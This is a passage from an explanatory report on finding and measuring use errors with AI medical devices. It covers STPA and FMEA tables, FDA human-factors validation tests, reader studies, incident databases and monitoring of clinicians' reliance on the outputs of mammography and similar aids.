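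A deeper problem with all these comparisons is that nobody knows the full list of hazards. A longer list may contain more real dangers or more items that will never happen. When one person does both analyses, as in the image-generator study, ideas from one can also carry over to the other. Two teams using the same method can differ as much as two methods do. The two English hospital teams that analysed the same antibiotics had only 17 of their 50 failures in common. A fairer study would give each method to several teams and compare their lists with what later went wrong.

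### Effort and priorities

STPA takes practice, and Thomas recommends training with a qualified instructor. It can also take a long time. Foote's team of seven met for an hour a month for a year, which is 84 person-hours of meetings if everyone attended, and each member spent several hours on the analysis between meetings. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people who manage the social and ethical risks of machine-learning products. The interviews suggested that FMEA and STPA could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

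Perreault and colleagues cite a review of 220 papers and 109 patents in which the largest group of complaints about FMEA concerned time, cost, poor repeatability and subjective results.

STPA has no built-in ranking, and none of the six STPA studies in the radiotherapy review ranked its findings. This makes it difficult for a hospital with 472 scenarios and two physicists to decide which to address first. Foote and colleagues added a screening step, setting aside 257 of their 496 unsafe control actions because existing checks would detect them, and worked on the other 239. This is practical, but it reintroduces the weakness of the detection score. Many of the actions they rated hard to detect involved someone failing to review information, and the existing checks also depend on people doing so.

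Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, found that existing uses of STPA did not cover how developers collect data and train a machine-learning model. They extended the control loops to include this work and tried the extended method on automatic emergency braking. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also adapts STPA to AI, with guidelines drawn from three case studies. For the mammography aid, the extended loops would include the people who chose the calibration cases. An analyst whose diagram covered only the hospital would see a misleading score but not its source.

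### One table for all the findings

A team using these methods could end up with a control diagram, a set of probabilities and a map of functions, but no clear list of what to fix. The team has good reason to record every finding in the use-error table, whichever method produced it. Regulators already expect the table for medical devices. Filling it in also requires the team to name a harm, a control and a test for each finding, which drawing a diagram doesn't.

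Faiella, Parand and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding healthcare failure mode and effect analysis*, added SHERPA and STPA to a healthcare version of FMEA and applied the combined method to giving medicines at home. They found it workable and helpful for identifying remedies for human error. In a study of radiotherapy, an Italian team combined task analysis and HEART with a version of FMEA in a method called SAPERO. The radiotherapy review found only one study that had used SAPERO.

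For the two running examples, the new entries might look like this:

| Finding | Source | Entry in the use-error table |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sees the grey symbol but doesn't know what it means | STPA with beliefs | A separate row from "misses the symbol", with its own control and test |
| Lead radiologist never hears about unmarked tumours | STPA control structure | A row for setting the operating point, with a yearly count of missed cancers as a control |
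| Second reader tends to repeat the first reader's miss | THERP | A note of the assumed dependence beside the row for missed tumours |
| Radiologist signs before the aid has finished | FRAM | A row for signing, with a block on the signature as a control |
| Outline vanishes after a tiny change in score | Machine-behaviour lens | A row for comparing this year's outlines with last year's |

Some of this does not fit in the FDA's nine columns. The team would need to add a column for the cause, including what the user believed and why, and another for the assumptions behind any probability.

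A table also separates related entries. If the lead radiologist raises the operating point, the change affects the row for missed tumours, the row for false marks and any estimate of how carefully her colleagues look. The control diagram shows these connections, so the team should keep it and give each row a reference to the loop it came from. Perreault and colleagues note that FMEA standards have always treated the table as a document that engineers update when they change the design or discover a new failure. The references let an engineer who changes the detection algorithm find every row that depends on it, including those in which the user's task has stayed the same.

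## User tests, reader studies and incident records

The rows in a use-error table are predictions, whichever method produced them. A manufacturer can check them by testing the finished product with users, comparing users' accuracy with and without the model, reading incident reports and monitoring the product after release. These checks detect different errors. For example, a test with 15 people will probably reveal a confusing button, but it may not include any wrong outputs, in which case it can't show whether users would accept them.

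### The validation test

The last column of the FDA's table lists the test for each control. For a critical task, this is usually a human factors validation test, in which people use the final design under realistic conditions. The FDA described the test in its 2016 guidance. The August 2026 revision did not fundamentally change it, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

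The manufacturer needs at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that would probably affect how they use it. The mammography aid might therefore need 15 radiologists who read images and 15 other people who set the operating point. The manufacturer's employees normally can't take part.

The test then runs roughly as follows:

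1. The team defines success for each critical task and trains participants as it would train real users.
2. It waits at least an hour, and sometimes a day or more, because people forget their training.
3. Participants use the device without help. They don't think aloud, since this would change how they work.
4. Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but corrects it in time.
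5. Participants answer knowledge questions, and an interviewer asks about every error.
6. The team looks for the cause of each error, changes the design where it can and tests the changes.

When a manufacturer finds a serious use error, the FDA expects new data showing that the fix works, even if the fix is only a clearer manual or more training.

This procedure is good at finding faults in a screen's design. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. Two others avoid the mistake but tell the interviewer that the menu confused them. The designers change the menu, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

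The test can also reveal mode confusion. In another of the FDA's examples, a device times out and returns to its previous settings while the user believes the new ones are still active. Participants can make this error only if they pause long enough for the device to time out, so a team that hasn't listed the device's states could easily run the whole test without triggering a timeout.

### What 15 people can show

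If a share *p* of users would make an error and *n* people take part, the chance that at least one of them makes it is:

P(error appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an error that 5% of users make, 15 participants give 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%.

| Share of users who make the error | 15 participants | 30 participants | 60 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 26% | 45% |
| 5% | 54% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 79% | 96% | Over 99% |
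| 20% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Not seeing an error in the test is also weak evidence that the error is rare. If none of the 15 participants makes it, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 18% of users would.

The FDA bases its minimum sample size partly on a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people tried a piece of software. Samples of 15 revealed an average of 97% of the known problems and never less than 90%. Samples of five averaged 86%, but one revealed only 55%. These results are reassuring about common problems but are little guide to rare ones. An error that 1% of users make would probably not have occurred among the 60 people, so it would not have been counted as a known problem.

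The FDA acknowledges that no formula gives the right sample size and treats 15 participants as a practical minimum. The test is meant to find faults in the interface, and the agency does not ask for an error rate. That is sensible for an infusion pump, since a badly designed menu will usually confuse more than one user in 20. It is less helpful for over-reliance, because almost everyone sometimes accepts a wrong output and the main question is how often they do.

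### Too few wrong outputs

The calculation above assumes that every participant has a chance to make the error, but participants can accept a wrong output only if the model produces one.

Suppose the model is wrong in 1 case in 100 and each of the 15 participants sees 10 cases. The 150 readings will include 1.5 wrong outputs on average. The chance that the test contains no wrong output is 22% if every participant sees different cases, and 90% if they all see the same 10. With no wrong outputs in the test, the manufacturer could truthfully report that no participant accepted a wrong suggestion, even though none of them saw one.

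A longer test is impractical. To collect 30 wrong outputs, the team would need about 3,000 readings, or 200 per participant. At two minutes each, those would take each participant nearly seven hours.

The team therefore has to plant wrong outputs. This fits the FDA's advice to consider rare situations in which a use error could cause serious harm. If the team plants two errors among each participant's 10 cases, 30 of the original 150 readings will involve a wrong output.

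The planted errors should preferably be mistakes the model has made. An engineer who invents them may label an obvious tumour "benign", which any radiologist would notice, whereas many of the model's real mistakes probably involve subtle tumours that radiologists also find difficult.

### How planting changes behaviour

If the aid is wrong in two of 10 test cases, a participant who catches one error early will probably check the rest more carefully than she would at work. The test then makes over-reliance look rarer than it is.

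The team can reduce this effect by starting with a run of correct outputs and spreading the errors out. Two errors in 60 cases, for example, give an error rate of about 3%. The team can also analyse each person's first planted error separately, before they have a reason to become suspicious. With 15 participants, that gives only 15 observations. If six of them accept the first error, the estimated acceptance rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%.

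Participants may also be less careful than usual because no patient can be harmed. The FDA allows for errors that arise only from the test. In one of its hypothetical examples, a participant doesn't check a component's expiry date because he assumes nobody would hand him an expired one. The FDA labels this a "test artifact" and calls for no redesign.

A radiologist who accepts a planted "benign" output could similarly explain that she assumed the manufacturer had given her software that worked. But she may well make the same assumption in her own hospital, where it would be automation bias. If the manufacturer dismissed her error as a test artefact, it would discard the finding it most needed. The team should decide before the test how to treat this explanation. The FDA also warns that many such explanations may mean the test was too unrealistic and needs repeating.

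Telling participants about the planted errors in advance avoids deceiving them but encourages them to hunt for mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to tell them beforehand that the software, like any such product, can be wrong, and to reveal the planted errors in the interview.

### Comparing readers with and without the aid

Even a well-planned validation test can't show whether the aid caused an error. A radiologist who accepts the aid's "benign" label for a subtle tumour might have missed the tumour anyway, so researchers need to know what she would have decided without the aid.

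In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA distinguishes testing the model alone from testing the "human-AI team". The team test measures whether the intended user does at least as well with the device as alone or with another device. The FDA notes that such reader studies, usually multi-reader multi-case studies, are typically the main evidence of performance for products that help doctors interpret medical images.

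In the fully crossed version of this design, every reader judges every case both with and without the aid. With 200 cases, the schedule might look like this:

| | First session | Second session, several weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Cases 1–100 with the aid, 101–200 without | Cases 1–100 without the aid, 101–200 with |
| Group B | Cases 1–100 without the aid, 101–200 with | Cases 1–100 with the aid, 101–200 without |

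Each comparison uses the same reader and the same image, so neither condition benefits from better readers or easier cases. The two groups work in opposite orders to balance the effects of practice. The gap between sessions gives readers time to forget the images. Researchers judge the answers against a reference, such as a biopsy, that the readers can't see.

The overall result can hide over-reliance. Suppose all 200 cases have a tumour, of which the aid marks 180, and a typical reader gets these results:

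| Tumours | Found alone | Found with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 180 that the aid marks | 144 | 162 |
| 20 that the aid misses | 12 | 7 |
| All 200 | 156 (78%) | 169 (84.5%) |

The reader finds 13 more tumours with the aid, so the team passes the comparison. But of the 20 tumours that the aid leaves unmarked, she misses 13 with the aid and would have missed eight without it. The net effect of the aid on these tumours is five more misses, which is the result for the use-error table. A complete study would also include healthy patients, to show whether the aid leads to more unnecessary tests.

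A manufacturer that reports only the bottom row answers the FDA's question about benefit but does not give the safety team the information it needs. The manufacturer already has the data for the other rows, so publishing them would take almost no extra work.

#### Readings that are not independent

If 20 readers take part, the study has 400 aided readings of the 20 unmarked tumours. This sounds like plenty, but readings of the same tumour tend to agree, because a faint one is hard for everybody. The usual correction for *k* cases, *m* readers and a correlation ρ between readings of the same case is:

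effective number of readings = k × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, the 400 readings are equivalent to about 83 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of readers would not raise this above 100, because there are only 20 tumours. To measure over-reliance more precisely, researchers need more cases that the model gets wrong. The FDA similarly warns that repeated observations of one patient can make a result look more certain than it is.

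Such cases are scarce in ordinary screening. In the first section's example, the aid left one tumour unmarked in 1,000 scans, so finding 20 such cases would take about 20,000 scans. Researchers therefore assemble sets of scans with a much higher proportion of cancers than usual. Readers soon notice this and may look harder, much as they do when a tester plants errors.

#### Cases that never reach the reader

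The FDA uses two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease to warn about software that rejects poor images. Both apps use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more images as low quality. That app may appear more accurate because many of the images it rejected were good pictures of difficult cases.

Suppose the stricter app analyses 80 of 100 images and gets 76 right, for an accuracy of 95%, while the other app analyses all 100 and gets 88 right. Counting the 20 images the stricter app rejected as errors lowers its accuracy to 76%. The FDA recommends this worst-case calculation. A reader study of the mammography aid should also include exams with an unanalysed image, since otherwise it can't show whether radiologists take the absence of outlines to mean that the aid found nothing suspicious.

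#### Longer studies and other users

Reader studies, like validation tests, are usually too short to show over-reliance that develops over months. For more complex devices, the FDA suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they then did. A large trial in working clinics, such as the Swedish screening trial, measures the overall benefit to patients.

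The crossed design is also poorly suited to studying mode confusion. If drivers drove the same route with and without lane-keeping, and the lane markings disappeared at some point, the surprise would work properly only once per driver, because a driver who had experienced it would watch for it on the next drive. Researchers would usually have to compare different drivers, and would need more of them.

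### What people report to the FDA

Incident reports can reveal situations that the team did not think to test. In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals send reports about medical devices to the FDA's MAUDE database (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again.

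*From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports from January 2015 to October 2021 on 25 machine-learning devices. Two researchers classified each report independently and then agreed on a single main cause.

| Main problem | Reports | Reports in which a patient came to harm |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 (93%) | 33 (13%) |
| Its use | 18 (7%) | 10 (56%) |
| All | 266 | 43 (16%) |

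Reported use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). About two-thirds of all reports described hazards that could have caused harm in other circumstances, and 4% described near misses.

Most reports had little to do with machine learning. Problems getting data into the device accounted for 82%, and 184 reports concerned mammography equipment, with faults such as moving parts that shifted unexpectedly. The researchers attributed 25 reports to errors by the algorithm.

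Of the 18 use problems, 11 were mistakes in operating the device. In one, a person planning radiotherapy from home on a small laptop moved the treatment target with an accidental click, and a later review didn't catch it. The other seven involved using a device for an unintended purpose or not following its instructions. Five people having heart attacks used a consumer electrocardiogram that reported a normal rhythm. The device could detect irregular heartbeats but not heart attacks, as its label stated. At least one of the five delayed seeking help.

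The manufacturer called these use errors, which is correct by the usual definition, but the users' mistake was easy to foresee. "Normal" on a heart monitor suggests that the heart is healthy, and a frightened person is unlikely to consult the label. A team could add this case to its FMEA table as a misread output, with a clearer message on the results screen as a control.

The ratio of 4.2 probably exaggerates how dangerous use errors are compared with faults. People may have to report a broken machine even if nobody is hurt, but they have little reason to report a harmless use error. Suppose users make 1,000 errors, 10 of which injure someone. If people report all 10 injuries but only 8 of the 990 harmless errors, 56% of the reports will describe harm, although only 1% of the errors caused any.

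### Newer analyses

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). The earlier analysis left out glucose meters because their approval documents showed no sign of machine learning, so the difference between the two totals doesn't show a trend.

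The reports contained little about the circumstances of use. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't indicate whether the person reporting it was a health professional. The event categories were also unreliable. Both reported deaths were apparently unrelated to the device. Reporters classified 91% of the events as malfunctions, but Babic and colleagues found that many were mistakes by users or technicians, such as using an expired test strip. A safety team that searched only for reports labelled as use errors would miss these mistakes.

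*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%). The researchers combined MAUDE data with safety notices from 18 European countries.

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Usage problem on record | 31 | 12 (39%) |
| No usage problem on record | 872 | 31 (3.6%) |

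After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with a usage problem were recalled at 3.33 times the rate of devices without one. The 95% interval was 0.97 to 10.71, so the true difference could be very large or close to zero.

Ren and colleagues found usage problems in the records of more recalled devices than any other type of problem, just ahead of software problems (11 devices) and wrong or unexpected outputs (10). They conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. Their data don't quite show this, because they recorded whether anyone had reported a usage problem with a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it, and one device could have several kinds of problem.

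In the same study, neither source had any report for 826 of the 903 devices. Yet 22 of these devices were recalled, and they made up half of all the recalled products.

### Why over-reliance rarely appears

None of these analyses has a category for a professional who accepts a wrong output in good faith. The databases may include such cases under other categories. If an algorithm misses a narrowed artery and a cardiologist agrees with it, an analyst who has to choose one main cause will probably choose the algorithm. The analysis then omits the cardiologist's part, much as an FMEA does when the team considers one failure at a time.

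Most cases probably never reach a database. Someone first has to discover the error, which may not happen until the next screening, then connect it to the software and decide that it was reportable.

Babic and colleagues add that a single case often can't show that a probability was wrong. Miscalibration becomes visible only across many patients, so incident reports, which describe individual cases, don't reveal it.

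Misread scores are just as hard to find. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that displays the log odds of diabetes instead of a probability. Log odds of 0.8 correspond to a probability of about 69%, and log odds of 0 correspond to 50%. A doctor who read these as 80% and 0% would make repeated mistakes, but there would be no malfunction to report. Under-reliance also goes unreported, because doctors who find a product useless tend to ignore it without telling the manufacturer.

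Car crashes are easier to investigate. After the fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, investigators had a definite event to explain and could examine what the driver had been doing. But if a driver fails to notice that lane-keeping has stopped and drifts back into his lane by luck, his error goes undetected, like the radiologist's.

The number of incident reports shouldn't determine how a team ranks over-reliance. A report can show that an error is possible, but a lack of reports is almost no evidence that the error is rare. *From model failure to system harm* notes that the literature has no single estimate of how often AI harms patients, because nobody knows the total number of uses.

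### Monitoring everyday use

Software can record each output and what the user did next, so a hospital can study how people use it before an accident happens. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance lists changes in users' behaviour among the possible causes of worsening performance that manufacturers could monitor. But the FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan for devices it clears based on their similarity to existing ones.

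Practice is less advanced than the recommendations. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 earlier reviews and found wide support for monitoring clinical AI in use, but little agreement on methods or on what result should prompt action. The FDA is still developing its approach. In August 2026, it requested comments on the monitoring of devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

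#### Agreement and override rates

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that users reject. The agreement rate is the remaining share. Suppose users override 7% of the mammography aid's suggestions in its first month and 3% a year later. The table shows three possible explanations for the drop, with counts per 1,000 suggestions.

| | Wrong suggestions | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Errors accepted |
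|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 30 | 40 | 7% | 20 |
| Users check less | 50 | 10 | 20 | 3% | 40 |
| Users judge better | 50 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 20 |
| The model improves | 15 | 9 | 21 | 3% | 6 |

The same fall in the override rate could mean twice as many accepted errors or less than a third as many. A hospital that sets an alarm at, say, 3% will therefore know when to investigate, but it can't tell from the alarm whether accepted errors have risen or fallen.

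Investigators need the right answer for a sample of cases to tell the explanations apart. They could have a second radiologist, who doesn't see the software's output, read some of the cases where its suggestion was accepted. They should also check whether the model has changed. An analysis cited in *From model failure to system harm* found that 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates.

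El Arab and colleagues describe "silent trials", in which a hospital runs a model on real patients before using it in their care. If the hospital hides the outputs from doctors, the trial can also provide a baseline. The hospital can then compare how often doctors make the same mistakes as the model before and after they see its outputs, much as the Madrid researchers did with family doctors. The comparison works only if the patients and the model stay the same.

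#### Time per case

As with the spinal scans, faster reading can mean more efficient checking or less careful checking. The average time per case also combines images with and without outlines, so the hospital should record times for the two groups separately. If a radiologist's time on images without outlines fell from 60 seconds to 20, the hospital would have good reason to test whether she still finds tumours that aren't outlined.

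For lane-keeping, a manufacturer could measure how long the driver goes without steering after the system drops to standby. If this time grows over months of ownership, drivers may be losing track of whether the system is steering, or they may be paying less attention. Only an interview or a test could show which.

#### Planted cases in routine work

A hospital can test reliance directly by adding old exams with known outcomes to radiologists' ordinary lists and attaching wrong suggestions to them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes such exercises. The software should reveal each planted case as soon as the radiologist signs it, so that it never enters a real patient's record.

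The more cases the hospital plants, the smaller the change it can detect. If 10 radiologists each receive one planted case a week, or about 125 per quarter altogether, a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of errors they accept is unlikely to be due to chance. With one case a month each, the hospital would have only 30 per quarter and could easily mistake the same rise for random variation.

Planted cases also take up time, and radiologists may resent what looks like a trap. The added errors could keep radiologists alert but could also lead them to reject more correct suggestions, so the hospital has to measure both effects. If planted cases do keep radiologists alert, they have become a risk control, and the hospital should expect reliance to grow again if it stops using them.

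### Returning the results to the table

Each result should change a particular entry. For the mammography aid, some invented results might lead to these changes:

| Check | Result | Change to the table |
|---|---|---|
| Validation test | Three of 15 radiologists sign before the aid has finished | Record the error as observed, add a block on the signature and test it |
| Reader study | Readers find 7 of 20 unmarked tumours with the aid and 12 without | Add both figures and the model version beside the row for missed tumours |
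| Incident report | A clinic takes "no findings" to cover a disease the aid can't detect | Add a row for this misreading, a clearer message and a comprehension question |
| Override rate | Falls from 7% to 3% in a year | Mark the acceptance rate as out of date and check a sample of cases |
| Planted cases | Accepted errors rise from 30% to 45% | Replace the old rate, review the control and look for a cause |

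Some errors will remain after every reasonable change. The FDA accepts a serious remaining risk only if the manufacturer shows that it can't practically reduce the risk further and that the benefits outweigh the risk. A reader study can measure both the benefits and the risk. In the example above, the aid helped the reader find 18 more of the tumours it marked but made her miss five more of those it didn't mark. A manufacturer could defend that result, but it should also ask whether a design change would help readers find some of those five.

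The manufacturer keeps the FMEA table, but the hospital has most of the evidence from daily use. A radiology department may notice that its override rate has halved without knowing that the manufacturer's risk analysis depends on the old rate. The manufacturer could solve this by telling hospitals which figures it assumed and how large a change they should report. Hospitals would also have to record which model version and operating point they were using, so that the manufacturer could tell which row of the table each new figure belongs to.
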